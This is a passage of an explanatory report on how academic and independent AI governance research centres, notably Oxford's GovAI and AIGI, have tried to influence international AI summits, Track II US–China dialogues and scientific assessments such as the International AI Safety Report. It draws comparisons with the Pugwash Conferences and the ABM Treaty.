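# The role of academic AI governance research centres in international AI diplomacy

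## Research centres, summits and unofficial talks: the background

Since 2023, governments have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at a series of international summits, and in the autumn of 2026 the United States and China held separate official talks on it. University researchers cannot commit a state to anything, but they contribute to this diplomacy by writing papers for summit hosts and running private meetings between experts from rival countries. Some leave for government jobs. University institutes can offer technical knowledge that a foreign ministry lacks, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a place to try out an idea before a minister has to defend it in public.

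It is much harder to tell whether an institute has added anything, because negotiations are confidential, many people give governments the same advice at the same time, and institutes that depend on grants have good reason to describe themselves as influential.

### The centres

In this report, an academic centre is a research institute that is part of a university or began in one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research programme at the University of Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford but is now an independent non-profit.

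Other bodies have close ties to a state. Yaqi Li's prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), cites the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Beijing AI institute launched in February 2025. Its members include two agencies with direct government ties. Li argues that this closeness gives Chinese researchers more influence at home but makes them somewhat less trusted abroad, because a Western co-author cannot easily tell independent analysis from an official line.

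Think tanks are distinct from academic centres but are often their partners in unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington, for instance, has run a dialogue on AI and security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) since 2019. These categories overlap, and a Chinese institute can be both on a campus and close to the state.

### The summits

The AI summit series has a new host each time and no treaty behind it.

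- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, with the United States and China among them, agreed a declaration on what the UK government (2023) called the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also announced a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a British AI Safety Institute to test models.
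- Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported.
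- Paris, France, February 2025, with India as co-chair. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint statement. ThePrint counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union as signatories; other counts give 61 countries and blocs.
- New Delhi, India, February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration that, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), contained no concrete commitments. It had 88 endorsements at the close and 91 a few days later, by the ministry figures in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Leading AI companies separately endorsed a set of voluntary commitments, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described.
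- Geneva, Switzerland, 21–22 June 2027. The theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

*Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) describes how the AI summits grew from 28 states and a few technology companies at Bletchley to more than 100 states and over 1,000 representatives in Paris. It also describes a shift in focus from safety and regulation towards the effects of AI already in use, above all in poorer countries. Research centres whose work was relevant to the British hosts in 2023 did not necessarily have anything as relevant to offer the Indian hosts in 2026.

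The number of signatures is a poor guide to what a summit achieved. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, but it signed the New Delhi one, which committed it to nothing concrete. If researchers had worked hard to secure the American signature in 2026, they could have succeeded and still changed very little.

Research centres can also take ideas to meetings outside the summit series. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists several from about six weeks of that summer. G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian, the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. A centre can send the same proposal to all of these meetings, which gives the proposal a better chance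 of being adopted but makes it harder to trace who picked it up from whom.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other experts, who have no authority to commit a state. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the experts in a private capacity.

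Rani's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* describes the two main accounts of why Track II talks might work. The first is that the talks generate ideas. Participants know what worries their own government but do not have to defend its position, so they can explore options that an official could not mention and pass on the good ones. The second is that the talks build trust. People who meet repeatedly learn how the other side thinks, and each government may then have more confidence that the other will keep an agreement. Both accounts depend on somebody passing the idea or the reassurance to a person with power at home, which the organisers of a meeting do not control.

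Participants tend to make modest claims for these meetings. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a consensus that would become public. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said that the talks offer "a sort of road map" of the other side's likely reactions, but that they need some support from both governments and cannot fill a gap in leadership.

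### How experts might move a state

The usual theory here comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the article that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, in Haas's definition, is a network of professionals whose expertise others recognise and whose knowledge bears on policy. They may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

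- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would change it;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound;
- a shared policy project.

Uncertainty gives experts a chance to influence governments. When a government's success depends on what other governments do, and it can only partly foresee the results of its own choices, raw data is of little help without someone to explain how the process works and where each course of action leads. These experts may tell ministers outright where the national interest lies, or may explain the problem so that ministers can work it out for themselves. A government that has changed its mind can then press others to follow. If the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the people who first argued for it.

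AI seems to meet the opening condition. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Few ministries can judge for themselves what that implies.

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, argue that ministers decide what they want and then promote the scholars who already recommend it. Because advice and policy then match, the experts appear to have influenced the decision. Haas partly agrees, writing that how far states follow expert networks still depends strongly on the distribution of power between those states. One study in the same issue, on the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts' agreement mattered only on questions that were not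 politically contested. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, takes something of a middle position with the "political selection" of new ideas, in which politicians choose from options that experts help to shape.

The realist reply is especially strong in Washington. Li's essay for China Focus describes two groups of specialists who seldom mix. Private foundations fund the safety-minded researchers who meet Chinese colleagues, while think tanks focused on security competition do the work that shapes congressional hearings and executive strategy. An administration can therefore find expert support for either cooperation or rivalry.

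The two views make different predictions. If governments merely select experts who share their position, they should hold that position before the experts arrive, and a change of government should bring a change of experts. If experts influence governments, a government's position should move after contact with them, in the direction they argued for, and should not move the same way in countries without such contact. Haas's contributors tried to compare positions both over time within a country and between countries. Later scholars did so less often. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research since 1992 had been limited to groups of scientists and to single cases.

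### The Pugwash scientists

The classic case of Track II diplomacy is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto against nuclear war. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other.

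Their best-known subject was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), a missile that shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists thought this defensive weapon was dangerous for two reasons, which Rani sets out. First, if one country builds a shield over its whole territory, its rival's cheapest response is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which speeds up the arms race. Second, shields make a crisis worse. A shield that would fail against a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that has already been hit. When both sides have shields, each therefore does better by firing first, and each knows that the other has the same incentive.

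Von Hippel (1989) reports in *Arms Control Physics* that in 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fuel an arms race and would not stop a determined adversary. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit such defences. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It allowed each side two missile defence sites, reduced to one in 1974, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

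The Soviet scientists did not accept the argument at first. Rani, who relies heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Much of the persuading seems to have happened in such side meetings, which the conferences had made possible. Soviet participants had personal and institutional ties to the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister and to the commission on arms control, but there is very little evidence that any scientist appealed to those leaders directly.

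Academic experts on arms control had a more direct route into government in Washington. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) describes a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control, held around 1960, that included Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow. All three later served as national security adviser to a president. American scientists still had to compete with other groups for policymakers' attention, whereas scientists in Moscow had privileged access because they were so respected.

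The Americans appear to have brought the idea to Pugwash rather than developed it there. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, told Spencer in *The impact of Pugwash* that the work was at first largely about educating scientists on both sides, and he gave the ABM as an example of that education working.

Historians disagree about how much further the effect went. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, credited its proposals with six agreements, among them the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test-Ban Treaty and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) makes clear that he was writing to justify continued state support for the group, so he had an incentive to present its results favourably.

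Soviet leaders had other motives. The two arsenals had reached rough parity, the arms race was expensive, and Brezhnev wanted an arms control success of some kind. Leaders may also have concluded that missile defence would never work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by banning it. Soviet officials did use the scientists' argument about stability, in public and in private, but Rani notes that they may have adopted American terms simply to make negotiation easier. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' case helped sway the leadership and that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. This is in some tension with Rani's guess that Pugwash did a good deal to bring the treaty about.

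It is also disputed whether the scientists acted independently of their governments. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front. In a 1982 letter examined in the conference paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, the physicist Andrei Sakharov complained that Soviet delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries" of a bureaucratic machine. China also controlled its delegation, and in the early 1960s the US State Department barred some government advisers from meeting Soviet scientists bilaterally under the Pugwash name. A delegate under close government control can still be a useful messenger, because the message will reach the officials in control, but such a delegate cannot easily bring home an unwelcome conclusion.

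Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, explain that these arguments are hard to settle because many of the papers remain classified and informal channels are designed to leave few traces. They judge that Pugwash arguably had an indirect influence on the climate of opinion and may have had a direct influence on policy.

Evangelista urges caution in applying this case to China and AI. Unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, which made the scientists special. Americans and Chinese have far more contact of every sort, and it is an open question whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access to their leaders.

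### A test of influence

The disagreements over Pugwash are easier to follow if one splits "influence" into three steps.

1. Access: officials hear the researchers.
2. Uptake: an official agenda, text or institution uses what the researchers proposed.
3. Effect on a state's position: a state accepts something that it would not have accepted without the research or the dialogue.

Access is the easiest form of involvement to show, but it is the weakest evidence of influence. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue, and most of the people who wrote them could truthfully say that they had contributed. Claims that an institution's ideas were adopted need more care. Yadav and colleagues, who work for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote that insights from its 22 pre-summit events would contribute to the leaders' declaration in New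 Delhi. They published this before the summit, so it was an expectation. Confirming it would require finding a passage in the final declaration that came only from one of those events.

Even identical wording would not be enough to show that a research centre influenced a summit text. In a hypothetical case, a university institute publishes a paper in March calling for "an early-warning channel for serious AI incidents" and briefs two delegations in April. In June the summit communiqué endorses the channel in the same words, and the institute prints the sentence on the cover of its annual report.

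That sentence could have come about in several ways. An official in the host government may have drafted the phrase in January and mentioned it to the institute's director, who liked it and wrote the paper. The official and the director may both have taken it from an older proposal in nuclear safety. The wording may have come from the institute at a time when every government already wanted such a channel and lacked only a name for it, which would be uptake without a change in any state's position. Or one government may have opposed any channel in February, then dropped its objection in May because the April briefing had persuaded its delegate. Only this last history reaches the third step, and even then one would need to rule out that the government had traded its objection for a concession on something else.

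The communiqué's text is the same whichever explanation is true, so political scientists use process tracing to tell the explanations apart. They take a causal claim about a single case and look for the evidence that each rival explanation would have left behind. Some evidence can only rule out a claim, and checking for it is called a hoop test because the claim has to get through it to survive. If a dated draft from January already contains the phrase, the March paper cannot be its origin, though the lack of such a draft would not prove that it was. Other evidence, called a smoking gun, can come close to establishing a claim. An example is a cable in which the delegate tells their government that the briefing has changed the case for objecting. Few people write such cables, so failing to find one does little to weaken the claim.

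Something like the January lunch does happen. After China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, American officials wanted to resume them. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the officials "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level and topics of renewed talks, and then negotiated through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks in 2023. A researcher who found those ideas in the notes of an unofficial meeting and later in an official agreement might well credit the scholars at the meeting, even though at least some of the ideas had come from the White House.

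In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that this was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track II dialogue. This stronger claim concerns the third step. Checking it would require evidence of what Beijing was prepared to accept before those talks and what changed its position, and governments keep such records closed for a long time. Evangelista, for example, found Millionshchikov's 1972 report in a Moscow archive for a book published in 1999.

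## Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and the Bletchley summit

Career moves are better documented in public than private conversations. People who worked at GovAI have gone on to AI companies and the British government, and some officials who organised the Bletchley summit later took fellowships at Oxford. The dates of these moves help to show which ones could have affected the summit.

### From Oxford to London

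GovAI began about ten years ago at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it with help from Jade Leung, then an Oxford doctoral student in AI governance. The best AI systems of the time played Go and Atari games and had little practical use, so governments did not yet need research on governing AI, but the founders expected that they would.

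GovAI left the university in 2021 and became a non-profit. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped its host, the Future of Humanity Institute, from hiring or raising money in 2020, according to the institute, which closed in April 2024. These restrictions would have given GovAI, a young centre that depended on grants, a clear reason to leave, though this is an inference from the dates. For its first years outside the university, GovAI operated under the legal umbrella of Effective Ventures, a charity with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. That is presumably why GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation.

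During that year GovAI's research team grew from 11 people to 17, and its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April. Its training programmes involve more people than its research does. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and hosted 81 fellows (the director's introduction to the same report gives 74), along with 15 research scholars on one-year visits. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. GovAI also lends staff to public bodies, which in 2025 included the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry responsible for AI.

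### Who moved where, and when

Leung ran research and partnerships at GovAI from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud, a business news site. She worked on governance and policy at OpenAI between 2021 and 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), and in October 2023 joined the British government's new AI Safety Institute, where she became chief technology officer. Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser in August 2025. In September 2026, under Andy Burnham, she became vice-chair of the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

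Dafoe joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2021 and is now its senior director for frontier strategy and governance. He also holds a visiting fellowship at AIGI, a programme within Oxford University that studies similar questions.

Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former education adviser, moved the other way, from government to academia. As the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, he led the work on the Bletchley summit and the founding of the AI Safety Institute, according to his government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. After leaving Downing Street in July 2024, he became a visiting fellow at AIGI. Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* reported that he kept the fellowship when he took a part-time post at DSIT in March 2026. He is now a director of the safety institute he helped to set up.

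Nitarshan Rajkumar advised the British technology secretary and helped to create both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. He too then became a visiting fellow at the Initiative. By November 2025 he was working on international policy at Anthropic. That month he, Leung, de Zoete and the minister for AI spoke at an event GovAI held in London to mark two years since Bletchley.

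These people plainly know one another and have easy access to officials, but whether their moves shaped the summit is much less clear. De Zoete and Rajkumar went to Oxford after organising the summit, so their fellowships cannot explain what they did in 2023. Leung joined the government only weeks before the summit opened, after Downing Street had published the summit's objectives. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, is a more likely source of influence because he was once seconded to the Cabinet Office as an AI policy specialist, but GovAI's annual report gives neither the dates nor the policies he worked on. Leung has probably had her largest effect on British policy since the summit, through her three years at the institute.

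### How Britain came to hold a summit

AI companies gained early access to Downing Street. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that de Zoete told the head of the civil service that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned in Washington that they could not fully explain how their own models behaved or say how dangerous they were. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and played him a convincing voice deepfake. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a meeting in the cabinet room in May, when Altman returned with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

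On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. Sunak announced the summit about a week later. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

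GovAI's proposals for the summit came after the decision to hold it. Its researchers held a small workshop without government involvement and published the results on 10 July, according to *On the UK Summit*, a blog post from the time. The workshop therefore did not influence the decision to hold a summit.

GovAI's influence on the summit's vocabulary is harder to judge. Leung, then at OpenAI, wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with GovAI researchers and others. The paper, published in July 2023, helped define "frontier AI", the term that the Bletchley Declaration uses. But the government's June announcement had already used the phrase "frontier systems", so the published paper cannot have been the source of the government's wording, although officials may have picked it up earlier from drafts and conversations.

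### What GovAI suggested for the summit

Garfinkel and Heim sorted the workshop's suggestions into six groups in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* States could sign a joint statement that at least acknowledged extreme risks as a global priority. They could take first steps towards new international institutions. Britain could present its own policies, including model testing and a plan for licensing developers. Companies could make commitments that competition would otherwise discourage, such as pausing development if a safety test gave a bad enough result. The summit could also teach people about the risks, and participants could agree to meet every year.

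Several people at the workshop also wanted China to attend. They thought Bletchley might be the only productive place for talks that included China, because the OECD and the G7 exclude it by default and the United Nations moves slowly. They also thought that Chinese policy on advanced AI was still easy to change, and that Beijing would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. One attendee disagreed, saying that Chinese participation could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim add that other governments might lose enthusiasm and that delegates might speak less freely.

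Most of these suggestions were modest, and a government could adopt several without changing any law. A separate group of researchers asked for much more.

### The certification proposal

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposes a global regulatory regime. The twelve co-authors included researchers at GovAI, Oxford and Cambridge, as well as two Microsoft employees. They note that the paper does not necessarily represent their employers' views. The plan excludes military AI because they expected arms control to progress more slowly.

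1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO). Together with the national regulators, the IAIO writes minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
3. The IAIO examines each country to see whether it has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies the country as a whole and leaves individual companies to the national regulator.
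4. Certified countries ban imports of any product with AI from an uncertified country in its supply chain. They can also stop selling AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.
5. After a transition period, the IAIO makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

If a country left its AI developers entirely unregulated, its companies could not sell AI products in any certified market. Foreign manufacturers also could not sell in those markets any cars that used these companies' models. The country's data centres would struggle to buy advanced chips. Its government would have to decide whether the freedom to leave AI unregulated was worth these restrictions.

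The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Each state would rather leave punishing rule-breakers to the others, because punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. Under this plan, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Members would therefore need to act together to stop enforcement, rather than to start it as under most agreements.

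Aviation, shipping and finance already have versions of this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't from operating in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

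"International Governance of Civilian AI" proposes certifying countries rather than companies, partly to protect industrial secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors into nuclear facilities, and some states are believed to have used the agency to learn about nuclear technology. If national regulators dealt with the AI companies, governments would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal their most valuable technology.

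Trager and colleagues are fairly open about the plan's weak points. If a few large markets left, others might follow until the strict version of the regime collapsed. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. In hindsight, the assumption in step one is a bigger problem. They thought it likely that licensing and liability rules would emerge in the leading countries within a few years, but President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A certified group without the United States would have to restrict trade with the country whose companies make many of the best models, and few governments would choose to do that.

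The request to the summit was that governments agree on milestones for setting up the regime and settle its structure within six months, while work on the standards continued separately. A smaller group of states could start first if a wide agreement proved too slow.

### What Bletchley produced

The table sets GovAI's main suggestions and the certification plan beside the results.

| Proposal | Result by the end of the summit |
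|---|---|
| A joint statement by states on extreme risks | The Bletchley Declaration |
| China at the table | China attended and signed |
| Regular summits | Agreement to hold more, with South Korea as the next host |
| Commitments from AI companies | Seven companies published their safety practices; companies agreed to give governments early access to models |
| A showcase for British policy | A national institute to test models, but no licensing system |
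| First steps towards international institutions | An advisory panel for a scientific report |
| Agreed milestones for a certification body | None |

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, though Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that the early-access agreement came with few details. Just before the summit, the government had also published 42 points of good practice for AI companies. The University of Cambridge published an account by one of the academics who rapidly reviewed six companies against them.

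Most of GovAI's less demanding suggestions came about, but the more demanding ones did not. The match is weak evidence of influence, because the government was already heading that way. In its June announcement, it had promised a discussion of frontier risks and a platform for further cooperation, which covers the joint statement and arguably the later summits. Other groups were also giving advice. *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describes months of conversations inside and outside government.

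The declaration's wording does reflect British pressure on other governments. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that, two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pushing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The signed text mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and some of those governments may have accepted language that they would not have chosen. However, British diplomats applied that pressure, and Sunak had heard the warning directly from company executives and leading scientists. Showing that GovAI added anything to his case would require internal documents.

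The workshop's advice on China was more distinctive, and the decision whether to invite China mattered more. Supporters of an invitation argued that a later one would be worth less, a point that a minister could have used against sceptics. It is not known whether any minister did, and Britain had its own reasons for wanting both AI powers at its summit.

The certification plan reached the first step of influence at most. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, which Trager wrote with Garfinkel, Anderljung and others, called Bletchley largely a success but pointed out that the declaration said little about how future summits would reach their goals. It suggested a working group to investigate whether the world needed new international institutions at all, whereas a few months earlier Trager had wanted governments to agree on the structure of one within half a year. His co-author Ben Harack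 was still presenting the certification plan in March 2024, in slides titled *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024).

### The dispute over money and placements

Critics think a small group of rich donors and AI companies set Britain's priorities in 2023. Spiked's polemic *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) argues that money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried "bought respectability" for fringe beliefs about AI, whose followers then "captured Westminster".

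Other critics are more careful. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that fears about human survival often distracted from present harms and from enforcing existing law. It cites a Politico article by Laurie Clarke on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the summit's definition of safety was too narrow to capture many important harms. *After the Summit* (2023), a University of Southampton paper, finds it "reasonable to suspect" that large technology companies strongly influenced the focus on long-term risks, since they have a record of playing down known problems and preventing rules to address them.

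Some of the evidence is easy to confirm. GovAI lists its main donors for 2025 as Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The companies' access to Sunak is also well documented. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) shows that he sought official advice in 2025 on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. A job offer two years later is weak evidence of his motives in 2023, but it does show how close the ties are between politics and the AI industry.

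Critics tend to wrongly treat donors and companies as one interest. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Licensing and trade bans of the kind Trager and colleagues proposed would also have cost companies a good deal, though large firms might tolerate rules that hurt smaller rivals more. If donors did buy influence over British policy, it did little to advance the most ambitious plan from the centres they supported.

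Donors may have had a slower influence by funding experts. One of Dunn's sources said that senior officials at the technology ministry "outsourced technical understanding to universities and institutions". When a government suddenly needs people who have spent years thinking about frontier AI, a few foundations will have paid the salaries of many of the people it finds. Those experts can bring the foundations' concerns into government without any lobbying.

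GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, defends this arrangement in the annual report, arguing that expertise inside governments is "uncomfortably scarce", so somebody has to train people. Donors can justify their grants in the same way. GovAI also states that its blog posts represent only their authors' views. Its recent research covers jobs, public opinion and legal work as well as catastrophic risk. Ciaran Martin, a professor of practice at Oxford, defended the summit in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, saying that "the alternative was nothing at all". The Southampton paper gives a similar counter-argument, that no other forum seemed about to organise cooperation on long-term risks.

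These are reasonable answers to the charge of capture, but they do not address how concentrated the funding is. GovAI's annual report does not give each donor's share of its funding, so an outsider cannot tell how much the organisation would lose if its largest donor withdrew over a disagreement.

The change of government in July 2024 partly tests the claim that placements determine policy. The new Labour government kept Leung and gave her more senior posts, and it brought back de Zoete, who had served a Conservative prime minister. British priorities changed anyway, while Leung was still working for the government. According to Dunn, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented AI to Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 as a solution to the government's problems. Three months later Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, and by November 2025 Opinio Juris' *The UK's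 Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described a sharp turn in British policy.

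## Scientific assessments written for governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

GovAI and its colleagues advised the British government without being commissioned, but governments also ask academics for assessments directly. Two now exist: the International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit, and the report of a UN scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel.

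Researchers who write at a government's request can easily get its attention. It is harder to decide how much say governments get over the text in return.

### The report that began at Bletchley

As host of the 2023 summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to review research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Bengio founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that grew out of a university.

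The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the UN. The EU and the OECD later gained a seat each. The report must describe where experts agree and disagree, and it may not recommend policies.

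A government's comment on a draft goes through several stages:

1. Outside specialists review the early drafts before the advisory panel sees anything.
2. The advisory panel then comments on a full draft, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups.
3. The writers use the comments they think appropriate.
4. If panel members still disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that all of them can accept. If they fail, the chair decides.
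5. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules on disagreement formally covered only the first two publications. They allowed a government to put its objection on record but not to remove a sentence. This gave governments less say than Bengio seemed to offer in an early UK government press release, which quoted him as saying that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing".

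Countries interpreted "expert" loosely. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes academics from Brazil, Chile, China and India, officials from France and Singapore, and a Sony executive for Japan.

The International AI Safety Report has had three main editions, each timed for a summit. The interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, drew on 75 experts, and the later ones on 100 or more.

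| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated advisers | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Paris |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | New Delhi |

The country that dropped out between the last two editions was the United States.

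A yearly report goes out of date quickly, so the team also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. In October, Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that significant changes in AI could happen within months and sometimes weeks. That update covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. In the second update, in November, Bengio and colleagues examined how companies and governments were trying to manage the risks.

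More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several came from the British circle around the Bletchley summit. Ben Bucknall of Oxford led a chapter, and the writing group included Sam Manning of GovAI and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung gave informal comments on drafts. A place on the writing team is an efficient way for a research centre to reach governments, since a single chapter goes to about thirty of them. AI companies discussed in the report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also reviewed drafts.

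The writers had "full discretion" over the content, but they are less independent of the British government than of governments that only nominate a panel member. Britain chose the chair and owns the copyright. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat, now together with Mila. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit and coordinates the edits after the panel has commented. The UK government (2025) described this arrangement as temporary until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. Britain is better placed than any other state to steer the findings, though none of this proves that it has.

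The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition. It covers "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. Bengio wrote that the narrower scope would help the report complement other efforts, including the UN's new panel.

### The UN panel and the vote on its members

An earlier group of UN advisers had recommended a scientific panel on AI, and governments promised one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic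 briefs. They are to summarise existing research and do no new studies.

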